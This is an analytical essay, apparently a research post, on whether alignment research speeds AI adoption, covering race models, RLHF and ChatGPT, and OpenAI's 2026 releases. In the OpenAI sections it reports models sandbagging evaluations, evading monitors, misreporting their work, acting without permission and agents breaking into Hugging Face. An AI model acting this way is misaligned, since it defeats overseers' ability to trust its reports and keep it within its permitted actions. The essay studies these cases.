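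Rivals' restraint also depends on how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled a race in which luck and effort both determine the winner. When luck matters enough, even competitors who know they are close don't cut corners on safety, because a slightly better chance of winning isn't worth the risk of an accident. These careful developers are more likely than reckless ones to offset a safety improvement by taking more risks.

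Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds large but incomplete compensation in a model of three frontier AI labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that gets ahead is more likely to win the market, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize for all of them. Gan bases the model's numbers on a scenario in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top experts in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

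In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance up to 66%. At the higher levels of productivity Gan tried, the labs' response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs take the computing power from their customers and race as fast as they can, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to about 54%.

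Gan's results also count against holding back safety research to slow the race. When safety research is only three-quarters as productive, the labs spend 95% of their computing power on capability and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. No single lab would find it worthwhile to wait, because safety researchers would learn too little in the extra time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-maximising firms that can either race ahead of what safety research has made safe or keep pace with it. In the model, faster safety progress makes keeping pace more attractive, but the firms may still race.

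These results are compatible with the threshold argument because the two concern safety work at different stages. Finished safety work makes it more attractive to release a system now, while safety work that people expect to finish soon makes it more attractive to wait. A breakthrough can have both effects if it fixes some problems immediately and shows that others will soon be solvable.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the 75% is a judgement made for a scenario, not a measurement. The labs in the model also can't change their speed as they learn more. The finding that compensation is only partial may not hold under all assumptions, but it shows that competition doesn't automatically cancel the benefit of safety work.

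### Adding structural harm

The race models cover only disasters. People could also lose influence without a disaster, and a firm that delegates work to AI has little reason to take that loss into account.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a simpler cost of the same kind. Each firm chooses what fraction of its workforce to replace with AI. It keeps all the money it saves on wages, but the displaced workers spend less, and the lost sales are spread across every firm. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm £30,000 a year and reduces spending by £40,000, divided equally among ten firms. The firm loses only £4,000 in sales and so gains £26,000, while the other nine lose £36,000 between them. In the model, firms can see the fall in demand coming and still automate, because each gains by doing so whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement to limit automation would fail for the same reason,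 but a tax on automation equal to the cost it imposes on others would correct the incentive.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that firms have reason to use AI without verifying its work, because they get the benefits while other people bear the risk of a catastrophe. Loss of human influence is harder to price than lost sales or even catastrophes. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly and leaves people well off, but in which nearly all activity eventually serves the operations of AI systems. Ordinary measures of income might not show this loss.

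An example with made-up numbers can show how large such a harm would have to be for alignment progress to make things worse. Suppose principals have many tasks. If they do a task unaided, their error is *s*, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. If an AI agent does it, the error is the agent's bias, *b*, which is the same for every task. The loss on each task is the square of the error. Principals delegate a task when *b* is less than *s*, so they delegate a share 1 − *b* of the tasks.

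Now suppose alignment improves and *b* falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The delegated share rises from 40% to 70%. The harm from bias is the share multiplied by *b*², so it falls from 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 to 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. Principals also avoid the errors they would have made themselves. After subtracting the harm from bias, their net gain rises from 0.117 to 0.261.

The structural harm is *c* multiplied by the square of the share of tasks delegated, so it grows faster as delegation spreads. When the share rises from 40% to 70%, the harm rises from 0.16*c* to 0.49*c*. The last column of the table shows the case where competition makes people delegate 70% of tasks even to the worse agent.

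| | *b* = 0.6, free choice | *b* = 0.3, free choice | *b* = 0.6, competition fixes the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks delegated | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Harm from bias | 0.144 | 0.063 | 0.252 |
| Principals' net gain | 0.117 | 0.261 | 0.072 |
| Structural cost | 0.16*c* | 0.49*c* | 0.49*c* |

If we count only harms, the improvement prevents 0.081 of harm and adds 0.33*c*, so it makes things worse if *c* exceeds about 0.245. If we also count the principals' net gains, the improvement is worth 0.144 to them, and it does more harm than good only if *c* exceeds about 0.436.

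If people did every task without AI, their errors would cause 0.333 in harm. On the second way of counting, progress is harmful if delegating everything would do about 1.3 times as much structural damage as those errors. People who think delegation could make humanity lose control of its future will find that easy to believe, but those who expect governments to share out the proceeds and keep people in charge will not.

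If competition fixes the share of tasks delegated at 70%, better alignment cuts the harm from bias from 0.252 to 0.063 and leaves the structural harm unchanged. Progress then only helps, however large *c* is. This is the extreme case of the view that unreliable AI would be deployed anyway. If competition had a weaker effect and pushed people to delegate 60% of tasks to the worse agent, better alignment would increase delegation by only ten percentage points. Counting net gains, progress would then be harmful only if *c* were more than about 1.27, nearly three times the threshold when people choose freely.

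Changing how structural harm grows with the share of tasks delegated makes less difference here. If the harm is proportional to the share instead of its square, the two critical values of *c* rise from 0.245 and 0.436 to 0.27 and 0.48. But if people lose their influence only after delegating, say, 80% of tasks, moving from 40% to 70% does no structural harm, and the next improvement might do a great deal.

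The effect also depends on how poor alignment is at the start. If alignment is very poor and *b* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, people delegate 30% of tasks instead of 10%, while the harm per task falls by only about 40%. The harm from bias rises from 0.081 to 0.147, even with no structural harm. Risk compensation therefore exceeds 100%, but principals are still better off because each delegates only when the agent makes smaller errors than they would. In this example, lowering *b* increases the harm from bias until *b* reaches two-thirds and reduces it after that.

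The example compares two levels of alignment rather than two dates, so it needs one more step to address Critch's worry about speed. Suppose the extra research brings the better level five years sooner. It then adds five years of gains and five years of structural cost, and the critical value of *c* stays the same. That critical value changes if governments would have used those five years to prepare, because *c* would then have been lower when delegation spread. It also changes if lost influence is hard to win back, because the cost would continue after the five years.

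Better alignment might also lower *c*, if loyal AI warns people that they are losing influence and helps them defend it. If *c* fell by half as *b* fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the structural cost would rise only from 0.16*c* to 0.245*c*, where *c* is the original value. Progress would then be harmful only if the original *c* were more than about 1.7, counting net gains. If *c* fell by more than about two-thirds, the structural cost would fall even though people delegated far more. But *c* could also rise, for example if AI that obeyed its owners perfectly let a few of them stop depending on everyone else.

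## RLHF and ChatGPT as a test case

OpenAI trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method Christiano had helped develop as a safety researcher there. RLHF is the subject of the best-documented dispute about how much an advance in alignment sped up adoption. In 2023 Christiano argued about its effects with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Christiano thought RLHF had brought powerful AI only slightly closer, while Habryka thought the effect was large.

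### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 for a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, perhaps because one assignment often follows another on a web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, wrote the story. The training had three steps:

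1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to various requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training.
2. The contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. A separate "reward model" learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. The language model answered more requests and the reward model scored its answers. An algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model so that it earned higher scores.

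A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. If the reward model scores two answers *r*₁ and *r*₂, it gives the first one this probability of being the contractor's choice:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being the one a contractor prefers, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices contractors actually made as probable as possible. The finished reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose data wasn't used in training about 70% of the time. That is close to the limit, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

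The reward model is only a stand-in for the contractors, so the language model may learn to exploit its mistakes. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the language model moved away from its supervised version:

reward = *r* − *β* × ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *p*_new and *p*_old are the probabilities that the current model and the supervised version would give that answer, and *β* scales the penalty. If *β* were 0.1, an answer that had become 20 times as likely would lose about 0.3 points.

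### A small model that people preferred

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

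Most of the test requests came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which may have favoured it. But the results were much the same with requests customers had written for GPT-3.

The improvement took little computing power. The RLHF step for the largest model used less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models. A company with no interest in safety could have read this as a reason to do alignment work.

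InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, but it was not always safer. When users told it to be toxic, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. They also asked whose preferences it had been trained to follow. The contractors chose between answers, the researchers told them how to choose, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the requests. A customer might want a model that kept people on its platform as long as possible, which those people might not want.

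### Why ChatGPT caught on

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and couldn't recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

Early in 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, arguing that the method didn't yet matter much to companies' revenue because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka said he was very confused by this, since he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, which he guessed had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

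Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, and anyone could easily try it, whereas GPT-3 was mainly for software developers. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, so with ChatGPT they saw several years of progress at once. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

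John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave an explanation closer to Christiano's. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that he thought ChatGPT had caught on because it was easier to use than models of similar quality that people had tried before. OpenAI had tested it on 30 or 40 friends and relatives, who basically liked it but didn't rave about it. RLHF could still have contributed, because a free chat window makes a model easier to use, but so does doing what people ask without a carefully written prompt.

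The InstructGPT experiment comes closer to separating the two. Contractors preferred the full RLHF version to a supervised version of the same size about 73% of the time, which counts against the claim that imitation works nearly as well. But this figure doesn't measure how much better they thought the RLHF version was, or how many people would have declined to use the supervised version.

Christiano instead compared two of OpenAI's later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The main difference was that only text-davinci-003 used RLHF with a reward model. He said he had seen only modest differences between them on similar tasks. But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, by imitating the outputs that reviewers rated highest. Other readers warned that OpenAI might have changed the training data or improved text-davinci-003 in other ways.

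One reader suggested that RLHF might do little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. Companies decide whether to release a product partly by how badly it could embarrass them, so RLHF could determine whether a chatbot is released even if contractors only slightly preferred the resulting answers. If the risk of offensive answers was preventing release, a comparison on ordinary tasks would miss most of RLHF's commercial effect.

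Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon gave Habryka an example. It was hostile to some users in February 2023, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method had produced a product too unreliable to sell. Another reader thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that better supervised models didn't. Some users also planted web pages for Bing to find so they could manipulate its answers, which made it a harder test than ChatGPT had faced. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because its training method is a guess.

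### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. About $100 billion of this was for start-ups and other new organisations, and the rest was spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Habryka guessed that investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that new products caused about half of this variation. Products would then account for a swing of $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. He thought this was a plausible share for the most successful AI product of recent years.

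Christiano had objected that if people credited every important event with this much influence, the effects would add up to far more than the real variation. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because some would push it up and others down. The squares of the effects add up, so the typical combined effect in billions of dollars is √(100 × 10²) = 100.

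Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of $200–500 billion, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2–5% more for a year would bring powerful AI about 7 to 18 days closer. Christiano guessed less than a week for a rise lasting only one year, and one or two weeks for a rise in total investment. He said the answer depended on, among other things, how quickly returns diminish and how much progress depends on skilled people.

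Habryka estimated a much longer time from the same $10 billion. He thought this money would fund work on artificial general intelligence more directly than most AI investment does, and so might count three to five times as much. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| Cause | Estimate by | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
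| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| $10 billion more investment, in one year only | Christiano | Less than a week |
| 2–5% more total investment | Christiano | One to two weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | One to four weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | Eight to sixteen weeks |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano would put ChatGPT's total effect on timelines lower and attribute a much smaller share of it to RLHF.

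All these numbers are guesses, and the investment total is especially doubtful. Another reader calculated that if four large technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each could hire about 55,000 people to work on it, which seemed far too many. The reader guessed that the major companies would spend $50 billion between them. With Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations, the total would be $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it.

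### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano's estimate for his own work is low partly because he thinks others would have developed RLHF anyway. In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that RLHF was very simple compared with many ideas, and that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, which at 0.3% over four years would be about four days.

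He thought Schulman's team would have built something equally good. Schulman plainly had the skills. When Patel later interviewed him too, he said in his introduction that Schulman had helped write the paper on PPO, the algorithm in the third step of RLHF. But Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted to see companies with no such connection to safety develop it independently. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

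Habryka also recalled that, before ChatGPT, Christiano had argued that RLHF was unlikely to have a large commercial effect, because otherwise more people who wanted to make AI capable would already have been working on it. Habryka admitted he might be misremembering, but if he was right, companies had overlooked a profitable method that safety researchers were developing. That weakens Nielsen's claim that companies will pay for alignment anyway, at least for methods whose value isn't yet obvious. It also makes the researchers who develop such methods early more responsible for the resulting speedup.

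One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano replied that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. He wanted RLHF early so that researchers could find out where it fails and start on harder problems. But the same reasoning applies to the harm. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, his work gave safety researchers an extra year to study it and companies an extra year to profit from it.

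### What an earlier arrival costs

Christiano told Patel that alignment is one part of what makes AI usable, so improving it contributes to every other harm AI can do, such as helping authoritarian rulers. He accepted that someone worried enough about such harms could reasonably think alignment research does more harm than good. He disagreed because he put more weight on the risk of AI taking over, and thought alignment research could reduce that risk significantly before it sped AI up by a year.

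He added that if alignment research uses up some of the extra time, it could do more harm than good only if people were also using that time for something else, such as making policy. Dai's argument suggests an exception. Solving an alignment problem that leaders recognise may leave less time for alignment problems that they don't, and the field could lose more than it gains.

By October 2023 governments were discussing AI much more than before ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT's publicity was probably still harmful on balance, but much less so than speeding up AI in general. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 or its successor might have caused the same alarm, with less time left before AI became dangerous. He also guessed that if AI were slowed by a year at that point, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of the delay. The remaining four to six months would still be valuable, because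 people were now using the time to prepare.

### Nielsen's reading

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, admired Christiano's essay but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten superintelligence. Nielsen compared ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post offensive messages in 2016. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, The New York Times would still be mentioning AI only briefly, deep inside the paper. He also compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. He reasoned that without those systems bombs would go off at random, so nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat.

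At that time Nielsen didn't quite oppose the work. He described a dilemma in which people might need practical alignment research to make AI safe, but doing it would bring the danger closer. By 2025 he mostly opposed it. In his later essay he wrote that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made ChatGPT more polite than earlier chatbots, and that the launch had helped start a furious race to superintelligence. He expected the pattern to repeat, with better alignment techniques keeping each more capable generation of AI acceptable to customers, governments and the media.

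Tay supports the idea that a sufficiently offensive chatbot can't stay public, but it doesn't show that only RLHF could have prevented ChatGPT from becoming another Tay. Christiano thought companies had other, cruder ways to fix most of the same problems. If so, ChatGPT without RLHF might have been somewhat worse but still popular.

### One researcher and the whole field

Nielsen was mostly writing about alignment techniques as a whole, whereas Christiano's estimate of a few days is for one person. Both could be right. Suppose two teams would each have finished RLHF in the same month. If one had given up, the method would have arrived no later, but if both had, it might have arrived years later. When researchers can replace one another, adding up their individual effects underestimates their combined effect.

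The sum can also be too large. If ChatGPT needed both RLHF and a free chat window to succeed, each would deserve credit for the whole $10 billion, because removing either one would have prevented that success. Habryka and Christiano may have disagreed partly because they were trying to divide credit between causes that worked only together.

A researcher deciding whether to take an alignment job needs to know how much one more person matters, while someone deciding whether to fund or discourage the whole field needs to know the field's total effect. Christiano's estimate, even if correct, doesn't provide that total, and ChatGPT's success can't show how much one more researcher would matter today.

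### Popularity and authority

The figures for ChatGPT measure users and money, not how much authority people delegated to it. At launch it could only produce text, and users decided what to do with that text. Someone who asked for ideas for a new career, for example, still chose the career. Earlier requests to InstructGPT suggest similar uses. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering.

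The investment that followed may have paid for agents that later took over decisions from people. To measure RLHF's effect on this delegation, researchers would need to know which decisions firms would have given to agents trained without it. They could have learned something about this in 2022 by giving some firms the supervised model and others the RLHF model through the same chat interface, then recording which tasks each group stopped checking. The InstructGPT experiment compared the two models, but its contractors judged only the answers, not whether they would let either model work unchecked.

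## Whether poor alignment keeps AI out of use

Without an experiment like that, the evidence has to come from what people did when AI misbehaved. Poor alignment stopped at least one major release in 2026. Firms that doubted AI's reliability more often restricted what it could do than kept it out altogether, and it is hard to tell how much of the unreliability came from poor alignment.

### OpenAI's releases after the Hugging Face break-in

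In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and was holding its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The pauses applied to research and training, not to products already on sale.

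Alignment was only one of the reasons. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, could carry out very serious cyberattacks, and a perfectly obedient model with that skill would still be dangerous if someone used it maliciously. Concern about misuse may also explain an earlier delay. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. If those concerns were about misuse, better intent alignment wouldn't have shortened the wait.

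OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pauses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also used alignment as a selling point, claiming to have made "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", as quoted by the AI news publication Transformer.

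But GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it managed to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers pushed it to. OpenAI said it took this trend seriously but still released the model.

The break-in doesn't seem to have deterred customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power. But OpenAI had just improved Astra's alignment, so this demand doesn't show that customers would have wanted a less aligned model as much.

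Misalignment can also restrict use by making AI more expensive to run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for misbehaviour took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It applied a similar system to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model used tools. If monitoring took the same share of computing power there, a company with a fixed amount of computing power could serve about 17% less of this work than without monitoring. Better alignment might eventually let the company monitor less and sell more.

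### The cancelled release

On 28 September, OpenAI abandoned its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, describes this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

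GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Jain said in a statement that the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to get round one that somebody put there on purpose. The same training could therefore make a model more capable and less aligned.

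Beaumont called this a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers waited instead for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol and a safety report on both, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The release came 50 days after the cancellation, but only 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra was due, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it.

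If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as the cancelled model, customers got that level of capability between two and seven weeks late. OpenAI may have intended to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November all along, in which case the cancellation didn't delay it. Engineers may also have moved to GPT-6.2 after the cancellation and finished it sooner as a result.

Meanwhile, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and could delegate more to it. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives existing prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, so the company also sold at least one smaller 6.1 model. Blocking a flagship model for a few weeks doesn't stop people from delegating to AI if the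 previous one is already good enough for many jobs.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The cancellation makes that believable, but the requirements still allowed the release of a model with some of the same kinds of fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both 6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

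Leaving out obstacles is a form of the dishonesty that helped sink GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI seems to have been willing to accept some dishonesty, but not as much as GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Its tolerance for misaligned behavior has changed over time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the system card reported that the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The break-in that followed, which made overstepping much harder to dismiss, may explain the change.

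These decisions fit Dai's revised argument, in which only some safety problems stop a release, better than his original one. Customers can easily understand why they shouldn't want an agent that misreports its work and ignores the limits of its job. The problem with a model that is harder to monitor is less obvious, and OpenAI twice released such a model. Poor alignment held back an OpenAI release in late 2026, and fixing the visible faults would have brought it forward by a few weeks at most. One company's decisions over a few months can't show how other developers would behave, and OpenAI made them under unusual public pressure.

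### A buyer that accepted the faults

The Pentagon's July 2025 contract with xAI, signed soon after Grok's antisemitic posts, is weaker evidence of indifference to alignment than it first appears. The Pentagon also awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that summer, so it hadn't chosen Grok instead of better-behaved models. xAI had also blamed the posts on a faulty update and withdrawn it, so officials could treat the problem as solved.

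We also can't infer much about delegation from the size of the contract. An office that buys access to a model can use it to summarise documents or let it choose targets. We would need to compare what officers let Grok do with what they let the other three companies' models do to know whether its behaviour led them to give it less authority. On the available evidence, this buyer's doubts about alignment didn't prevent a purchase, but it's unclear whether they limited how it used the model.

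### Cars, hospitals and other regulated uses

Regulators can keep an AI system out of use even when its owner wants to sell it and customers want to buy it. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main American rival, kept operating and by mid-2025 was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

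The comparison supports the idea that trustworthy AI spreads further, but it is much weaker evidence about intent alignment. Cruise's car failed to recognize that somebody was underneath it, which was a fault in its perception rather than its aims. California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which was a matter of the company's honesty. General Motors attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. A car with better perception, or a more candid company, might have saved the business without any progress on alignment.

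In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that safety already limits how fast AI spreads where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods. Few use more complex machine learning, and none use transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because a complicated model is harder to test for every situation that will arise.

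Safety may not be the only reason. If a complicated model predicts people's behaviour barely better than a simple one, an agency has little reason to switch, even if both are safe. The list of 50 uses can't separate these explanations.

Their main example of a failed test comes from a tool made by Epic, a hospital software company, to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In the company's records, it could therefore partly copy a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

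The sepsis tool shows why hospitals should be careful, but hospitals were using it, so it is at least partly evidence that faults don't keep AI out of use. The tool failed because its developers chose the wrong information. A system trying its best to help doctors would have failed in the same way, so the fault was not one of intent alignment as Christiano defines it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation often enforces the limits they describe. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly in such uses, and they take seriously the complaint that existing rules are too burdensome.

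In regulated uses, proof of safety probably brings adoption forward. Alignment research would speed adoption only where a regulator's doubts are about what the system is trying to do, or where better-aligned systems are easier to test. Regulators could also withdraw permission, as California did, which should make the structural risk from added delegation easier to manage than in an unregulated market.

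### Agents at work

Most firms that use AI agents for office work don't need a regulator's permission. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how such agents get into use despite their faults. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 respondents whose systems were already in use or on trial.

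When Pan and colleagues asked builders about their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Another 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle, although fewer than half of the builders put even this broad category first.

They then asked how agents reach production at all if they are so unreliable. The answer was that teams keep them on a short lead:

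| What Pan and colleagues asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents that take at most ten steps before a human intervenes | 68% |
| Agents that take fewer than five | 47% |
| Agents whose results people check for correctness | 74% |
| Agents that mainly serve the organisation's own employees | 52% |
| Interviewed teams whose agents follow a fixed sequence of tasks | 16 of 20 |

One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. Another team's agent investigates faults in live software but can only write reports for engineers, who make any changes themselves. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict checks on its work.

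These firms had not waited for reliable AI. About 80% of those surveyed wanted higher productivity, and among those who had compared agents with other ways of doing the same work, 83% preferred the agents. The firms' doubts affected how much authority they gave the agents. Critics of the halt assumption are right that firms adopt unreliable AI, but Critch can still be right that firms would give more reliable AI more to do.

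It is unclear whether alignment research would supply that reliability. Pan and colleagues found three recurring problems in their interviews: teams had too few tests for their particular task, agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complicated, and agents were hard to fit into older computer systems with their own security and compliance rules. Poor alignment might sometimes cause the mistakes, but teams would still need tests for a better-aligned model and would have to fit it into their older systems.

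Some teams had trouble even with better models because they had written their instructions and checks around one model's behavior. Switching to a newer model could break them, so one team kept old models running alongside the new. For firms like these, a breakthrough in alignment would be another upgrade to test. Pan and colleagues also suspect that human involvement could continue after the faults that now justify it are fixed, because teams have deliberately designed it into their systems.

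The study probably understates how often distrust keeps firms from using agents at all. All the participants built agents, and Pan and colleagues recruited many of them through conferences, an online course and professional networks. A bank that considered agents in 2025 and decided not to trust them would probably not appear in it. The results also describe models that are now more than a year old, and firms may since have loosened their limits on agents. There is fairly good evidence that unreliability limited delegation to business agents in 2025, but poor evidence on how much of that unreliability was misalignment.

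### More capable agents

People who work on AI disagree about which improvements would most help companies sell agents. In one online discussion, a participant thought poor alignment was probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents that use tools, because business buyers care whether an agent follows instructions and keeps personal data private. Another replied that a company would get far more for its money by making models cheaper or more capable. The first accepted that a performance breakthrough would usually be worth more, but thought it would be harder to achieve because companies had already done so much work on performance.

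Capability has grown fast enough to explain a lot of new delegation by itself. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

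Clients in 2025 had little reason to worry about an agent's alignment when it would fail about 39 of 40 projects. The index doesn't show why agents failed, so better alignment could explain some of the rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3%, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

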